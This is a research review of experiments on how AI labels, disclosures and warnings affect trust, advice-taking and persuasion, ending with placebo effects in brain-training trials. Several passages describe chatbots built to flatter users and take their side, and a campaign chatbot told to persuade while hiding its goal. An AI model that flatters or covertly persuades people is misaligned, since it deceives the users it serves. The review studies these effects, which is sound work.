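Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed 2,280 people written answers to four medical questions, including one about giving up smoking. ChatGPT had drafted all the answers, and a doctor had checked them. The researchers attributed them to a doctor, to an AI or to a doctor working with an AI. In the first of two experiments, people rated the answers 0.27 standard deviations less empathetic and 0.28 less reliable when they were attributed to an AI than when they were attributed to a doctor. Ratings were still lower than for a doctor alone when the answers were attributed to a doctor working with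 an AI. The label had no significant effect on how easy people found the answers to understand.

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a similar penalty for emotional support in nine studies with 6,282 people. Participants described their own emotional situations and received AI-written replies, which they rated as more empathetic and supportive when told that a human had written them. Participants who suspected that an AI had helped with a supposedly human reply also rated it lower. But the researchers did not assign these suspicions, so a cold reply might have caused both the suspicion and the lower rating.

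Every reply in those experiments involved an AI, so they cannot show whether the penalty outweighs any real advantage in what the AI writes. In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) varied both the actual author of a message and the author named on its label. AI-written messages made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but an AI label made them feel less heard. According to a summary in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, the two effects cancelled out when the labels were accurate, so people felt equally heard by either source.

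Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, used the same design with medical questions from an online forum. Each person read one reply, from either ChatGPT or a doctor on the forum, and rated its empathy from 1 to 5. These were the averages among 1,454 people:

| | Label names a chatbot | Label names a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot wrote the reply | 3.30 | 3.65 |
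| Doctor wrote the reply | 2.33 | 2.58 |

The chatbot's replies scored about 1 point higher than the doctors' under either label. Labelling a reply as a doctor's instead of a chatbot's raised its score by only about 0.3 points. With honest labels, the chatbot's lead was 3.30 − 2.58 = 0.72 points, so an open-label comparison would still favour the chatbot but would understate the advantage of its text by about a quarter to a third.

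Ruben and colleagues excluded people who failed an attention check, summarised the question wrongly or misidentified the stated source. They kept 978 people who had seen the doctor label but only 476 who had seen the chatbot label. If the groups started out equal in size, they excluded about 20% of the doctor group and 60% of the chatbot group. The remaining groups may therefore differ in more than the label they saw, which could bias the comparison.

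Whether a label raises or lowers trust in a system probably depends on what people think computers are good at. In the experiment on terminology, people rated software against humans from 1 (worse) to 5 (better), with 3 meaning equally good. The average was about 3.8 for predicting the weather but 1.9 for diagnosing mental illness. Reis and colleagues suggest that people may find medical AI dehumanising or think it neglects their individual circumstances.

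Expectations can therefore bias studies in either direction. If a study compares people who have an AI tool with people who have no help, on a task that seems to suit computers, optimism may inflate the tool's measured benefit. If it compares an openly labelled AI counsellor with a human one, the label may lower the measured benefit of the AI's replies.

The penalty also depends on what researchers compare the AI label with. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a sycophantic chatbot, designed to flatter them and take their side. Some saw a label saying it was an AI, and others saw no label. The AI label changed no perception by more than 0.08 standard deviations. If the four groups were about the same size, each estimate has a margin of error of roughly 0.11,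 so this experiment rules out a penalty as large as the 0.27 for medical advice. The label probably mattered less here because people in a live chat already assumed they were talking to an AI, whereas Reis and colleagues compared the AI label with a claim that a doctor had written the text.

### What people do with the advice

Researchers often measure advice-taking by asking people for a numerical estimate before and after they see the advice. The weight a person gives the advice is then:

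weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If someone guesses 100, sees advice of 140 and changes their guess to 120, they have moved halfway towards the advice and given it a weight of 0.5. This weight measures what people do after seeing a particular piece of advice, which a rating of trust does not.

*AI Washing* (Leffrang and Mueller, 2023) compared labels in two incentivized online experiments on numerical prediction. People followed the same advice more closely when a label suggested that a human adviser had more expertise. Labels for software, such as "artificial intelligence" and "statistical model", changed how people perceived it, but a more impressive label did not lead them to follow its advice more. The result for human advisers shows that the task could detect a label effect, so the lack of an effect for software is more informative than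 it would be alone, though it doesn't establish that the effect is zero.

Some labels do change how much people use an algorithm. *Preventing algorithm aversion* reports five studies, again with incentives, in which 1,167 people could choose an algorithm or take its advice on financial or health-related tasks. People used the algorithm more when it was labeled as learning. That label may have worked because it gives people a reason to expect better predictions over time, whereas "artificial intelligence" describes the kind of technology but not how accurate it is.

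In the medical-advice experiments, the AI label affected people's stated intentions more than their behavior. In the second experiment, it lowered their stated willingness to follow the advice by at least 0.31 standard deviations. All participants could then save a link to the platform that had supposedly produced the answers. Of those who thought an AI had written the answers, 18.5% saved the link, compared with 19.3% of those who thought a doctor had.

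The 95% interval for that difference runs from about −6 to +5 percentage points. A label effect of 0.31 standard deviations would be a drop of about 7 points, so the label probably affected saving the link less than it affected stated willingness. But saving the link doesn't show that someone would follow medical advice, since people may have been curious to try an AI chatbot.

The experiment with the sycophantic chatbot came closer to measuring the influence of advice itself. Some participants saw a warning that the chatbot was sycophantic, and others also read about the effects this could have. Both warnings made the chatbot seem less objective and its answers seem worse, but they had limited effect on how susceptible people were to its advice. They also didn't make people feel less understood or cared for.

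People can distrust a source and still use its advice, partly because they can judge the advice directly. In the survey experiment *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, people considered advice from a nurse more credible than the same kind of advice from an AI, but the source mattered less than whether the advice seemed intuitive.

A label can also change how much work people do. In Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work*, Nikolova describes an experiment in which everyone saw the same three campaign slogans. Half were told that a marketing professional had made them, and half that AI marketing software had. Those told it was software were 13% less likely to contribute a slogan of their own. Participants' beliefs about AI could therefore affect an uplift study that depends on voluntary effort, even if they never use AI.

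### Choosing a source before seeing what it offers

People who must choose between a human and an AI before seeing a response cannot judge its content, so they have to rely more on the label. In the four studies reported in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, participants chose whether a human or ChatGPT would respond to them. They picked the human 57% to 62% of the time, according to *The AI Empathy Paradox* on Michael Inzlicht's website. Yet participants rated the AI's responses as more empathetic after seeing them.

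Labels can affect people's behaviour as well as what they say. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI and What Policymakers Should Know* describes research in which people generally preferred human advice to AI advice when making decisions for themselves, but showed no significant preference when they evaluated content as bystanders.

In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated a fictional doctor. Mentioning that the doctor used AI, even for administrative work, lowered ratings of competence by 0.14 to 0.27 points. Willingness to make an appointment fell by more, from 3.61 to between 3.15 and 3.32. The appointment was hypothetical, so the experiment measured intentions rather than choices.

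Labels can also affect choices without changing what people think of a system's abilities. When Klesel and Messer showed energy ratings alongside the performance ratings of two supposedly different language models, the odds that people would choose the energy-saving one rose more than twelvefold. Many were evidently willing to give up some performance to save energy. A study that lets participants choose an AI system may therefore measure such preferences as well as expectations of performance.

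### How a description can change the conversation

People's beliefs about a chatbot can change what they type to it as well as how they judge its replies. Because the replies depend on what people type, two people who read different descriptions of the same model can receive different help from it. This can't happen when everyone reads the same written answer. It also means that the effect of belief on a study's results can differ between systems.

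Pataranutaporn and colleagues argue that this created a feedback loop in their experiment. They used two automatic tools to score how positive or negative each message was. Among GPT-3 users who came to think the chatbot was manipulative, both sides of the conversation became more negative over time. Among those who thought it was caring, the chatbot's messages became slightly more positive, although the change was significant with only one of the two tools. The users' own messages did not become more positive, which does not fit well with a loop in which kinder users produce a kinder chatbot.

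A more basic problem is that Pataranutaporn and colleagues grouped people by the motive they reported perceiving after the conversation, not by the description they had read. People's belief that the chatbot was manipulative could have resulted from an unpleasant conversation instead of causing it. The published statistics also appear to treat every message as independent, although each person exchanged dozens of messages with the chatbot. This would make the trends look more certain than they are. The descriptions themselves had no significant effect on conversation length, which averaged 42 to 45 messages.

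Morabito and colleagues provide better evidence for this route because they randomly assigned their descriptions of language models. The descriptions affected people's messages more in the acronym task than in the other tasks, and the researchers suggest two possible reasons. The acronym task was the most open-ended, so the user's input had more influence on the result, and a description's effect may also grow as a session goes on. If either explanation is right, studies that use short tasks with fixed answers could underestimate how much expectations matter when people work with a chatbot for hours.

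### The most and least exposed measures

Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, combined 146 studies that compared people's responses to a human partner and an artificial one, such as a chatbot or a robot, when both performed equally well. On average, people saw the artificial partner as less competent and less likeable, with small-to-medium differences. They also treated it less generously, for example by sharing less money with it, and this difference was medium to large.

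Trust did not differ significantly on average, whether researchers asked about it or measured how much people relied on their partner. The evidence for no difference was strong for reliance and objective task performance, but ambiguous for stated trust, which also varied widely between studies.

These averages do not isolate the effect of a label, because many of the artificial partners also looked different from the human ones. The difference in likeability was no longer significant when their appearances matched. The studies date from 2003 to 2024, so many involved systems far less capable than current chatbots.

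Stated intentions and ratings of empathy, competence and quality are among the measures that labels affect most. Changing the stated author of an identical text can move them by about 0.3 standard deviations, and describing a chatbot's motives can move them by more. Labels can also affect whether people choose a human or an AI if they choose before seeing what either offers. Labels affect advice-taking less when people can judge the advice themselves and have something to gain from being right, although the learning label did have an effect.

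Objective performance is the outcome least susceptible to expectation effects, but researchers have to measure it directly because users' impressions are a poor substitute. Morabito and colleagues found that people's opinions of a model changed according to whether it had met their expectations and whether they felt more capable after using it. The quality of the work they had produced with it did not predict these changes.

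## Are people persuaded differently when they know the speaker is an AI?

Researchers usually measure AI persuasion by asking people their opinions before and after they read a message or talk to a chatbot. Participants often know or can guess that the words come from an AI. If this knowledge affects how much their opinions change, the result may not apply to a bot that poses as a human, or to a human who uses the AI's arguments.

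Knowing that the speaker is an AI could make people more or less receptive to its arguments. They may think of an AI as neutral and knowledgeable, and they may find it easier to concede a point when no other person is there to see it. An experiment with an openly identified AI would then overstate how persuasive its arguments are on their own. But people may also discount what a machine tells them, as they did with medical advice in the experiments by Reis and colleagues. The experiment would then understate how persuasive the same arguments could be if they seemed to come from a human.

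*Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a review by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), reports that experiments have also often found people to be more sceptical of persuasive texts labelled as AI-written. Several of these experiments asked people to judge the text or its source, so those that measure opinions before and after reading are better evidence on persuasion.

### Labels on written messages

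In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans a message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote all the messages. Some participants were told that the author was an expert AI model, some that it was a human policy expert, and some were told nothing about the author. They rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

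Support rose by 9.74 points on average. It rose 1.04 points less with the AI label than with the human label (95% interval from 2.89 less to 0.80 more), and 0.11 points more with the AI label than with no label (1.73 less to 1.96 more). The labels also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

The paper's title is stronger than these results justify. The data do not rule out that the AI label reduced the message's effect by 2.89 points, or about 30%. When the researchers excluded people who did not believe the label, the gap between the AI and human labels grew to 1.82 points, with an interval that only just included zero. Older participants' views shifted about 3 points less with the AI label than with the human one. That difference remained after a correction for multiple tests, but the researchers found no similar difference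 by political party, education, prior knowledge or experience with AI.

The experiment's labels did change who people thought had written the message. Without a label, 31% thought an AI had written it, 39% thought a human had, and the rest were unsure. With the AI label, about 95% thought an AI had written it. But both labels claimed expertise, so the results may not apply to a label that says only "AI-generated".

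### Conversations about conspiracy theories

The question matters most for a 2024 finding that a short conversation with a chatbot can substantially weaken people's belief in a conspiracy theory. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) point out that their original experiments introduced the chatbot as a neutral AI system, so participants might have deferred to it because they thought it was impartial, regardless of its arguments.

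In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested this with 955 people who held either a conspiracy belief or another belief that most experts would reject. GPT-4o argued against each participant's belief for two rounds. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to an "expert". They also varied whether the model wrote in a human-like style.

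Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points out of 100, and confidence in the other beliefs by about 5. Neither the label nor the writing style made a significant difference. Boissin and colleagues also report a Bayes factor of about 518,000 in favour of a statistical model that leaves out the label, the style and every interaction involving either. That model drops six terms at once, though, so if the evidence is spread evenly, the factor is about 9 per term, which is moderate evidence.

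A more serious limitation is that many participants may not have thought the expert was human. In comments at the end, 45% of those in the expert group clearly described a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the other 34% wrote too little to tell. If a label works only by changing what people believe about the speaker, then:

effect of the label = change in the share of people who hold the belief × effect of holding it

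If many people didn't believe the "expert" label, the comparison could understate the effect of thinking the speaker is human. For example, if thinking so made a conversation 4 points more persuasive but the label convinced only 45% of people, the expert and AI groups would differ by just 1.8 points. Boissin and colleagues still found no difference when they excluded people who had detected the AI, but the excluded people may have differed from the rest in other ways. More people dropped out of the expert group (47.5%) than the AI group (42.7%), although the conclusion held when the researchers assumed that nobody who dropped out had changed their mind.

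### Evidence that a human label persuades more

*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) found a clear difference between labelling the speaker as an AI and as a human. British and American adults with negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine each described a conspiracy theory about the pandemic that they believed. The language model Claude Sonnet 4 then argued against it for three rounds. One group knew they were talking to an AI. Another was told that their partner was a communication student, a journalist or a social worker in training. A control group talked to the AI about the fire department.

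The researchers did more than Boissin and colleagues to make the human label believable. They delayed the replies, added occasional spelling mistakes and ran the experiment only during office hours. They gave both groups replies in the same human-like style to keep the messages comparable.

Average confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by 12.9 points when the speaker was labelled human and by 7.1 when it was labelled AI, and rose by 0.8 in the control group. The difference between the labels was 5.9 points (95% interval 2.6 to 9.2). The supplementary tables of the preprint version, *Chatbots Reduce Health-Related Conspiracy Beliefs*, give a slightly wider interval of 1.9 to 9.9 under less restrictive statistical assumptions. The researchers had expected the AI label to work better, because people might feel less threatened by a machine and consider it more neutral, but participants rated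 the supposed human as more neutral than the AI.

The main weakness is that Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people in the human-label group who doubted they were talking to a human, and recruited replacements. The AI-label group had no equivalent exclusion. People who see through a deception may also be harder to persuade, so removing them could make the human label look more effective than it is. The researchers acknowledge this. They found that the excluded people were similar to the others in age, education and initial belief, but this does not show they were equally open to persuasion.

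Excluding these 87 people from the human-label group could explain most of the difference between the labels, but probably not all of it. The 182 who remained changed by 12.9 points on average, compared with 7.1 points in the AI-label group. By a rough calculation, including the excluded people would reduce the gap from 5.9 points to about 4 if they had changed as much as the AI-label group, and to 1.7 if they had not changed at all. The gap would disappear only if they had become about 5 points more confident in their conspiracy theories.

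Ballot and colleagues suggest two other reasons why their result differs from that of Boissin and colleagues. People may be especially wary of AI on health topics, and attitudes to chatbots may have worsened between the two experiments. A third possibility is that the human label was more convincing. People who knew they were talking to an AI may also have found its blunt, misspelled replies odd, although Boissin and colleagues found that a human-like style worked equally well under both of their labels.

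The kind of human also matters. In *Artificial Influence?*, 1,690 Americans discussed a false or unsupported belief they held with GPT-4o, which researchers presented as ChatGPT, an expert on the topic, or another survey participant who disagreed. All three versions made people less certain of their belief. GPT-4o was more persuasive when presented as an expert than as a fellow participant, but not significantly more persuasive when presented as ChatGPT. People may therefore respond differently to "human" and "AI" labels partly because they assume different levels of expertise. But expertise alone cannot explain the result on health conspiracies, where a supposed student or trainee was more persuasive than the AI.

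### Warnings that an AI is biased

Changing how neutral people think an AI is can affect how much it persuades them, even when they all know it is an AI. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, for example that rent control is beneficial. ChatGPT, running GPT-4.1, argued against the belief for three rounds. Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources aligned with the opposing political party. The stronger version of the warning also showed a picture of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

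Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a 0-to-4 scale without a warning and by 0.86 points with the stronger warning, which DiGiuseppe and Robison calculate as 28% less persuasion (95% interval 16% to 40%). The milder warning reduced persuasion by 23%. Among people who initially held the belief strongly, 34% reversed their view without a warning and 22% did so after the stronger warning.

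The stronger warning also led people to write more and argue more with the chatbot. The warning may therefore have worked partly by changing the conversation, and not just by making people give less weight to the same arguments. But most of the chatbot's persuasive effect remained, so perceived neutrality cannot be the main reason it changed minds.

Costello and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about conspiracy theories by changing one feature of the conversation at a time. In their first experiment, with 1,290 Americans, the standard conversation reduced belief by 10.9 points. Two of the other versions changed how the researchers introduced the AI or the exchange:

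- When they told people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, belief fell by 9.1 points.
- When they presented the conversation as a debate with the AI, belief fell by 11.9 points.

Neither result differed clearly from the standard version. No group was told that the speaker was human, so this experiment tests whether the AI has to seem neutral or friendly, but not whether the speaker has to be an AI. Most of the remaining versions changed what the model wrote or how the researchers measured belief. In the only one that clearly weakened the effect, researchers told the model to persuade without facts or reasoned arguments, and belief fell by just 3.8 points.

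The groups were too small to rule out a moderate effect of revealing the AI's goal. Costello and colleagues estimate that revealing the goal made the conversation 1.8 points less persuasive, but their 95% credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval, runs from 6.1 points less to 2.5 points more. They also combined three experiments and found that the conversations worked better for people who trusted AI more. People with fairly low trust still lowered their belief by about 11 points more than a control group. The researchers measured trust instead of assigning it, so other differences between trusting and distrustful people could explain the pattern.

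### Disclosing that a chatbot wants to persuade

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies that provide chatbots to make sure users know they are interacting with an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested whether this disclosure makes a chatbot less persuasive, and whether it helps to disclose the chatbot's goal.

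The researchers assigned each of 1,500 British adults to one of 60 policy issues. All participants talked to the same chatbot, which ran the model GPT-5.6 Terra and represented a campaign for the policy. They instructed the chatbot to persuade with facts and evidence and not to reveal this goal. Participants had to exchange at least two rounds of messages and could continue for up to six. They rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

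One group saw no disclosure. A second saw a prominent "AI-generated" card before the conversation and a banner throughout it. A third saw the same card and banner and could also read the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to conceal its goal.

| Disclosure | Average increase in support |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
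| AI label, persuasive intent and instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label made practically no difference. After adjusting for the policy issue and other factors, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimated its effect at 0.06 points, with a 90% interval from −1.97 to 2.08. They had decided in advance to treat an effect smaller than 3.7 points in either direction as negligible, and an equivalence test confirmed that the effect was within those limits. The label also had no meaningful effect on how warmly people felt towards the chatbot or how manipulative they found it.

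But the label gave people almost no new information. In every group, 98% to 99% of participants said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot. Nearly 30% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. If believing the speaker is an AI halved persuasion, a drop of about 6 points, a label that changed this belief in only 1 person in 100 would reduce average persuasion by less than 0.1 points.

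The experiment therefore shows that labelling an obvious chatbot has little effect, which is useful to lawmakers. It leaves open whether people would be equally persuaded if they thought the speaker was human, and whether a label would have an effect on a social-media post whose author is unclear.

By contrast, the disclosure of intent told most people something they didn't know. It reduced persuasion by about half compared with the AI label alone, a difference of 6.8 points (95% interval 4.4 to 9.3). Participants who saw it were more aware that someone had tried to persuade them, said they argued against the chatbot more in their heads, and found the conversation more manipulative. They also considered the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it.

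This disclosure combined several pieces of information, so the experiment cannot show which one mattered. The order to conceal the goal may have been especially damaging because it reveals dishonesty as well as an intention to persuade. Participants may also have guessed that the researchers expected them to resist. Woodley and colleagues suggested a limit of 0.20 standard deviations for such demand effects. An effect near that limit would be about 5 points on this scale, enough to explain much of the reduction. However, Woodley's team used quite different tasks, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did not tell participants what result they expected.

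Costello and colleagues found only a small effect when they told people that an AI would try to change their minds. Their warning may have had less effect than the one in these results because it was much less detailed and said nothing about concealment. People may also notice the persuasive intent without a warning when a chatbot immediately disputes a conspiracy theory they have just described, whereas a chatbot that presents facts about a policy can seem merely informative. The intervals of the two experiments also overlap, so chance could explain part of the difference.

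### Warnings about flattery

The sycophantic chatbot experiment in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* measured the chatbot's influence by asking people whether they had been in the right in a personal conflict and whether they intended to apologise or repair the relationship in some other way. A warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong reduced their trust in its morality by 0.18 standard deviations, but reduced their belief that they had been in the right by only 0.08, which was not statistically significant.

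The evidence that such warnings do not work is weaker than the title suggests. The researchers had planned to conclude that a warning made no meaningful difference only if they could rule out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations. They tested two explicit warnings on two outcomes, and three of the four results did not meet this standard. For example, the interval for the effect on feeling in the right runs from a reduction of 0.19 to an increase of 0.03.

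Every participant also talked to a flattering chatbot, so the experiment did not measure how much the flattery influenced people. If it had made them feel only 0.2 standard deviations more in the right, a warning that halved its influence would have had an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, about what the researchers observed.

### Comparing the labels and warnings

The table below shows each effect as a percentage of the average opinion change without the label or warning. Negative numbers mean less persuasion. For the messages Gallegos and colleagues tested, the baseline is instead the average change across all groups. The intervals are approximate because they don't account for uncertainty in the average change.

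| What people learned | Comparison | Change in persuasion | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author is an AI (Gallegos and colleagues) | No label | +1% | −18% to +20% |
| Author is an AI (Gallegos and colleagues) | Human label | −11% | −30% to +8% |
| Speaker is an AI (Ballot and colleagues) | Human label | −45% | −71% to −20% |
| Speaker is an AI (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | No label | 0% | −19% to +20% |
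| AI will try to change their minds (Costello and colleagues) | Introduced as a neutral AI | −16% | −56% to +23% |
| AI is biased against their party (DiGiuseppe and Robison) | No warning | −28% | −40% to −16% |
| AI's persuasive intent and instructions (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | AI label only | −52% | −71% to −34% |

None of these experiments found that people were significantly more persuaded because they knew the speaker was an AI. There is therefore little support for the worry that chatbots are persuasive because people think they are neutral, although chatbots do persuade less when people see them as biased. Most of the evidence suggests that an AI label has little effect, but the experiment on pandemic conspiracies suggests that an openly identified AI may sometimes be much less persuasive than the same AI posing as a human.

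Whether participants know a chatbot's purpose is probably a larger source of error than whether they know it is an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr took their most persuasive instructions, including the one telling the chatbot to hide its goal, from an earlier large experiment. A result obtained with such instructions may be a fair guide to the effect of a covert campaign, but it could be about twice the effect on people who know the chatbot's purpose.

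### Contests between AI and human persuaders

Many studies compare AI persuaders with human ones. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no consistent difference between them, but results varied widely across studies. Unlike most label experiments, these comparisons change the actual speaker. They may also change participants' beliefs about the speaker, because people can often recognise an AI from its writing. Any difference in persuasion may therefore come from the arguments, those beliefs or both.

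In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated a social or political question against either GPT-4 or another participant. In some debates, the opponent received personal details such as the participant's age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that people would agree more with their opponent after the debate were 81% higher than when they debated a human who didn't have them (95% interval 26% to 161%). Without the details, GPT-4 was not significantly more persuasive than a human.

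The original paper also reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with the personal details than without them. Salvi and colleagues withdrew this finding in *Author Correction* (2026) because of a calculation error. The correct p-value is 0.07, so the advantage over humans may not be due to personalisation.

Salvi and colleagues did not tell participants whether their opponent was a human or an AI, but asked them to guess after the debate. About three-quarters of those who had faced GPT-4 guessed correctly. Those who had faced a human did no better than chance, and 48% thought they had debated an AI. The share who believed their opponent was an AI was therefore about 27 percentage points higher in the GPT-4 debates.

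People who thought they had debated an AI also moved further towards their opponent's view, with 37% higher odds of greater agreement than people who thought they had debated a human. Salvi and colleagues warn against concluding from this that believing in an AI opponent makes people easier to persuade. People may find it easier to concede to a machine, or they may have guessed that their opponent was an AI because its arguments were so good.

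An invented example shows how the second explanation could produce such a gap even if belief had no effect at all. Suppose half the participants hear strong arguments and move 10 points towards their opponent, while the other half hear weak arguments and move 2 points. Afterwards, 80% of those who heard strong arguments guess that their opponent was an AI, compared with 40% of those who heard weak ones. The average movement is then:

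- among people who guessed AI: (0.8 × 10 + 0.4 × 2) / (0.8 + 0.4) = 7.3 points
- among people who guessed human: (0.2 × 10 + 0.6 × 2) / (0.2 + 0.6) = 4.0 points

The people who guessed AI moved 3.3 points further, although their guesses had no effect on how far they moved. Random assignment does not prevent such a gap, because researchers assign the opponent, not the guess. Restricting a study to people who guessed wrongly does not help either, because it selects people who heard unusual arguments or judged them unusually.

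Salvi and colleagues also adjusted their statistical model for people's guesses about whether their opponent was an AI. This reduced GPT-4's advantage when it had personal details about its opponent from 81% to 70%. They conclude that beliefs about the opponent are not enough to explain the result. This adjustment has the same weakness, because the quality of the arguments can affect both the guess and the change of opinion.

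As a rough estimate, if belief caused the whole 37% difference, it would raise the odds in the GPT-4 debates by about 9%, because this belief was only 27 percentage points more common there. Without that bias, GPT-4 with personal details would still have an advantage of about 66%. To explain the whole result, the effect of belief would have to be several times larger than the correlation suggests. That is possible if some other factor hides its true size, but the experiment gives no evidence of such a factor.

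In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) also left the speaker's identity open. They told people taking a ten-question quiz that their chat partner could be a human or an AI and might or might not be helpful. The partner, either a human or the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to steer them towards an answer that was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Human persuaders earned money for successful persuasion. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, which gave them a reason not to follow bad advice merely to please the researchers.

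When Claude argued for an answer, people chose it 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% when a human argued for it. The gap was larger for wrong answers (45.7% for Claude and 35.4% for humans) than for right ones (88.6% and 85.1%).

All quiz takers received the same instructions about their persuader's identity, but the two groups probably still held different beliefs about it. Claude wrote about 70 words per question and human persuaders about 14, so many quiz takers could have worked out which they had. Their beliefs may also have changed during the quiz. Claude's success rate started about 13 percentage points above the human persuaders' rate and fell by about 1 point with each question, while theirs stayed steady.

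Liu and colleagues suggest that people learned to discount Claude's arguments after noticing it was wrong. When quiz takers had remained confident in the right answer despite Claude's arguments, they later followed its advice less often, 60.5% of the time instead of 72.6%. The same experience with a human persuader made no significant difference. People may forgive a human's bad advice more readily than a machine's, or they may find Claude's style easier to recognise and resist once they have seen it fail. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to randomly assign the persuader's stated identity, independently of who was really writing.

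## How much of the benefit in trials of therapy apps and brain training is expectation?

Trials of brain-training games and therapy apps have the same problem as trials of AI assistants, because participants can usually tell which program they are using. Psychologists have studied expectations in these fields for longer than AI researchers have in theirs. Their experiments suggest that expectations may raise scores on some tests of thinking, but that training can also have effects of its own. In trials of therapy apps, people who receive an inactive version also improve, though some of them would have improved without it.

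### Why an active control group is not enough

Researchers often give the control group another activity that takes as long as the treatment, called an active control. Boot, Simons and colleagues (2013) argued in *The Pervasive Problem With Placebos in Psychology* that this rules out a placebo effect only if both groups expect the same improvement. After ten hours of memory exercises, people will probably expect to do better on a memory test, which they probably wouldn't expect after ten hours of crosswords. Expectations also have to match on each test, since the crossword group might expect the larger gain in vocabulary.

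Boot and colleagues used the example of action video games, which earlier studies had found to improve attention and perception more than slower games do. In two surveys of 200 people each, participants watched a short video of either the shooting game Unreal Tournament or a slower game, Tetris or The Sims. They then learned about the tests from the earlier studies and predicted whether playing the game they had seen would improve their scores. According to the University of Illinois' *Placebo effect largely ignored in psychological intervention studies*, people expected more improvement from the action game on exactly the tests where the earlier studies had found larger gains.

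Given this match, a placebo effect could explain the gains, but the match doesn't prove that it does, because people may simply be good at guessing what a game trains. A shooting game obviously involves spotting things quickly, so people could correctly predict that players would get better at this even if expectations had no effect.

The same method can also provide evidence against a placebo explanation. Trials had found that walking improves thinking more than stretching and toning does. In *Is the Effect of Aerobic Exercise on Cognition a Placebo Effect?*, Stothart, Simons and colleagues (2014) described one of these two programmes to each person in an online study. Among the 171 people analysed, those told about stretching expected about as much improvement as those told about walking, and if anything slightly more, so expectations seem unlikely to explain walking's advantage. However,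 the researchers had excluded people who said they knew of a link between aerobic exercise and thinking. Those people probably expect the most from walking, and real trials may include them.

### Two flyers and an hour of training

Cyrus Foroughi and colleagues tried to produce a placebo effect in an actual training study, which Jarrett (2016), in *Are the benefits of brain training no more than a placebo effect?*, describes. They put up two flyers on a university campus. One advertised a study of "brain training & cognitive enhancement" and mentioned the benefits of training, while the other only asked for participants. Fifty people signed up, and all of them did the same things:

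1. They took intelligence tests.
2. They spent an hour on the dual n-back task, in which people follow one stream of letters or numbers by ear and another by eye. They have to notice when an item repeats the one n places earlier, and n increases as they improve.
3. They took more intelligence tests the next day.

People who had answered the suggestive flyer improved on the intelligence tests, by the equivalent of five to ten IQ points according to Cosmos' *Is brain training a sham?*. Those who had answered the neutral flyer did not, though both groups did equally well on the training task. An hour of practice is too little to plausibly raise intelligence, so Foroughi's team took this as strong evidence of a placebo effect.

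The main weakness is that people chose which flyer to answer. The suggestive flyer may have attracted people who were more eager to improve and who tried harder on the second set of tests. Those who answered it also believed more strongly that intelligence can change, either because the flyer persuaded them or because they already thought so.

In *The Mindset of Intelligence Is Not a Contributor of Placebo Effects*, Liu, Zhang and Zhou (2021) examined this belief separately. They openly advertised the purpose of their study and compared people who thought intelligence could grow with people who thought it was fixed. After an hour of training, the groups did not differ significantly in working memory (the ability to hold and use information for a short time) or fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems). This makes the belief a less likely explanation for Foroughi's result,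 but people who answer different flyers may differ in many other ways.

According to Jarrett, most published brain-training studies had used suggestive recruitment, but George Mason University's *Positive Results From Brain Training Programs May Stem From Placebo Effects* reports that Foroughi said his results did not invalidate them. BrainHQ, which sells brain training, points out that a flyer alone cannot explain a difference between randomly assigned groups who all responded to the same recruitment. In one trial it cites, memory improved four times as much with brain training as with educational DVDs and quizzes. BrainHQ's argument is a fair reply to the flyer experiment but does not answer Boot and colleagues, because people who read the same flyer can still form different expectations when some get a training program and others get DVDs.

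### Experiments that assigned expectations at random

Tsai, Buschkuehl and colleagues (2018), in *(Un)Great Expectations*, avoided self-selection by assigning both the training and the expectation. For seven days, 122 students practised either a visual n-back task or general-knowledge questions. The researchers also showed them a presentation about a fictitious neuroscience study, telling some students that training would improve their performance on different kinds of tasks and others that it would help only with the kind they practised.

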